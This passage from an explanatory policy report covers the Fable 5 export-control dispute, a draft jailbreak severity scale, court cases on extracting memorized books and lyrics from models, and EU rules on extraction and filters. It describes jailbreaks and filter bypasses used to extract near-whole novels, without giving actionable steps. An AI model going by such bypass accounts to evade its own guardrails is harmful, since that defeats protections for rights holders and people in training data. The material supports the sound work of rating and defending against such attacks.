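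Accounts of the negotiations also conflict. An anonymous senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly and hadn't taken the request for repairs seriously. An anonymous source close to the company said that the government gave no details in its first call and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The department's reasoning is hard to check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government hadn't published the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress the decision rested on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler also said other government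 departments hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't have to. According to CyberScoop, Senator Warner questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the action.

The directive's legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised that using software over the internet didn't count as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

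It is unclear which changes persuaded the government to relent. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody had explained how Anthropic had addressed the concern about access by foreign nationals. The new classifier also hindered defenders, because by Anthropic's own account the behaviour it blocked involved only routine defensive work.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

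Without an agreed way to rate a jailbreak, a company can call it trivial while a government treats it as an emergency. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale uses four scores to assign a jailbreak a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

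| Score | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level help with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

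If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the company has no quick repair, or if one answer is dangerous enough by itself, such as the details of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have rated as serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

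This makes sense for measuring what a jailbreak adds, but it makes the rating depend on the comparison models. As freely available models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower rating even though the harm it could do hasn't changed. The scale also builds in Anthropic's main argument from June. If other models could do everything in the Amazon report, that finding would be rated CJS-0. A government that disagreed about the comparison would probably disagree about the rating too.

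Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but want similar scales for other severe dangers. They also want independent experts to hear appeals when companies grade their own reports. Ferreira describes a similar rating that the Frontier Model Forum later proposed.

### Extraction evidence in American courts

When a model reproduces a book, the company behind it may be sued for copyright infringement. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, which depends partly on whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market. AI companies argue that training is fair use because a model learns from books to write something different. Evidence that a model outputs long passages unchanged weakens that argument.

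In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled largely in favour of companies that authors had sued for training models on their books. Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors had brought compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books to a legally significant extent.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, the authors who sued didn't claim that Claude had given users infringing copies. Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users, and wrote that the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing. He held that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books wasn't, and Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated copies.

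In Kadrey v. Meta, the evidence was that Llama models would produce no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but stressed that these authors had presented the wrong arguments and too little evidence. As Cooper notes, the judge wrote that proof of harm to the market for the books could count against fair use.

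Later research has changed the evidence more than the law. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had partly memorized books including *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs in Kadrey. That doesn't contradict the finding about outputs, because a user could probably extract much less than the model had memorized. The extraction of nearly whole novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet is closer to the evidence missing in Bartz, although it required a bypass.

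How easily a model reproduces copyrighted text may matter a great deal in court. In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times presented long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI replied in 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had broken the terms of use. A court might accept this kind of argument and attribute text extracted by bypassing a filter to the user, or it might focus on whether the model contains a copy, in which case the method of extraction might not matter.

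Weak studies could also be used as evidence in court. Cooper published the critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* after current or prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper this way. A judge who took the paper's headline figure at face value could be badly misled. Cooper had raised some of the problems privately with its lead author in March 2026, before the paper came out.

### An agreement to keep the filters

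In Concord v. Anthropic, filed in 2023, music publishers alleged that Claude reproduced their song lyrics on request. In January 2025 the judge approved an agreement that settled this part of the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. It may change the guardrails but not make them materially less effective. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate promptly.

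Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement did not settle whether training on the lyrics was legal. In March 2025 the judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on them while the case continued. The agreement did give the publishers a named channel and require Anthropic to respond, which many jailbreak testers lack. Enforcing the promise would still require testing a guardrail before and after a change to show that it had become materially less effective.

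### The German ruling on song lyrics

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by having the memorized lyrics in its models and by displaying them in the chatbot's outputs. Because the requests had been so simple, the court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the outputs. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying to analyse text, didn't cover memorization.

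The German ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. If higher courts uphold it, an output filter would not be a complete defence, because it could stop the chatbot from displaying lyrics but would not remove the copy in the weights.

The model produced the lyrics easily, which made it simple to prove that it contained them. Much memorized text would never appear in any realistic number of tries, and the ruling also leaves open the difficult question of whether such text is a copy at all.

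### What European regulators ask

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a developer that trained a model on personal data can treat the model as anonymous, and so outside data protection law, only if two risks are insignificant. One is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. The other is that ordinary queries could produce such data, whether or not the user intended it.

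Regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the opinion lists resistance to known extraction attacks among the evidence they may examine. These attacks include probabilistic extraction, so testing each passage only once could miss a relevant risk. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a model that rarely reveals a phone number might pass or fail depending on how many tries the regulator considers realistic.

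The opinion also mentions output filters as a way to reduce the risk to individuals when a company relies on its legitimate interests to justify processing their data. A filter can therefore help a company comply even if the model isn't anonymous, though it helps much less once the company publishes the weights.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to keep their models from reproducing protected training material in ways that infringe copyright, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Both commitments apply whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another firm, so a filter only in its own chatbot might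 not be enough.

The code requires signatories to name a contact for copyright holders and to let them submit complaints electronically. It sets no maximum for near-verbatim recall and no minimum match length for a filter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.
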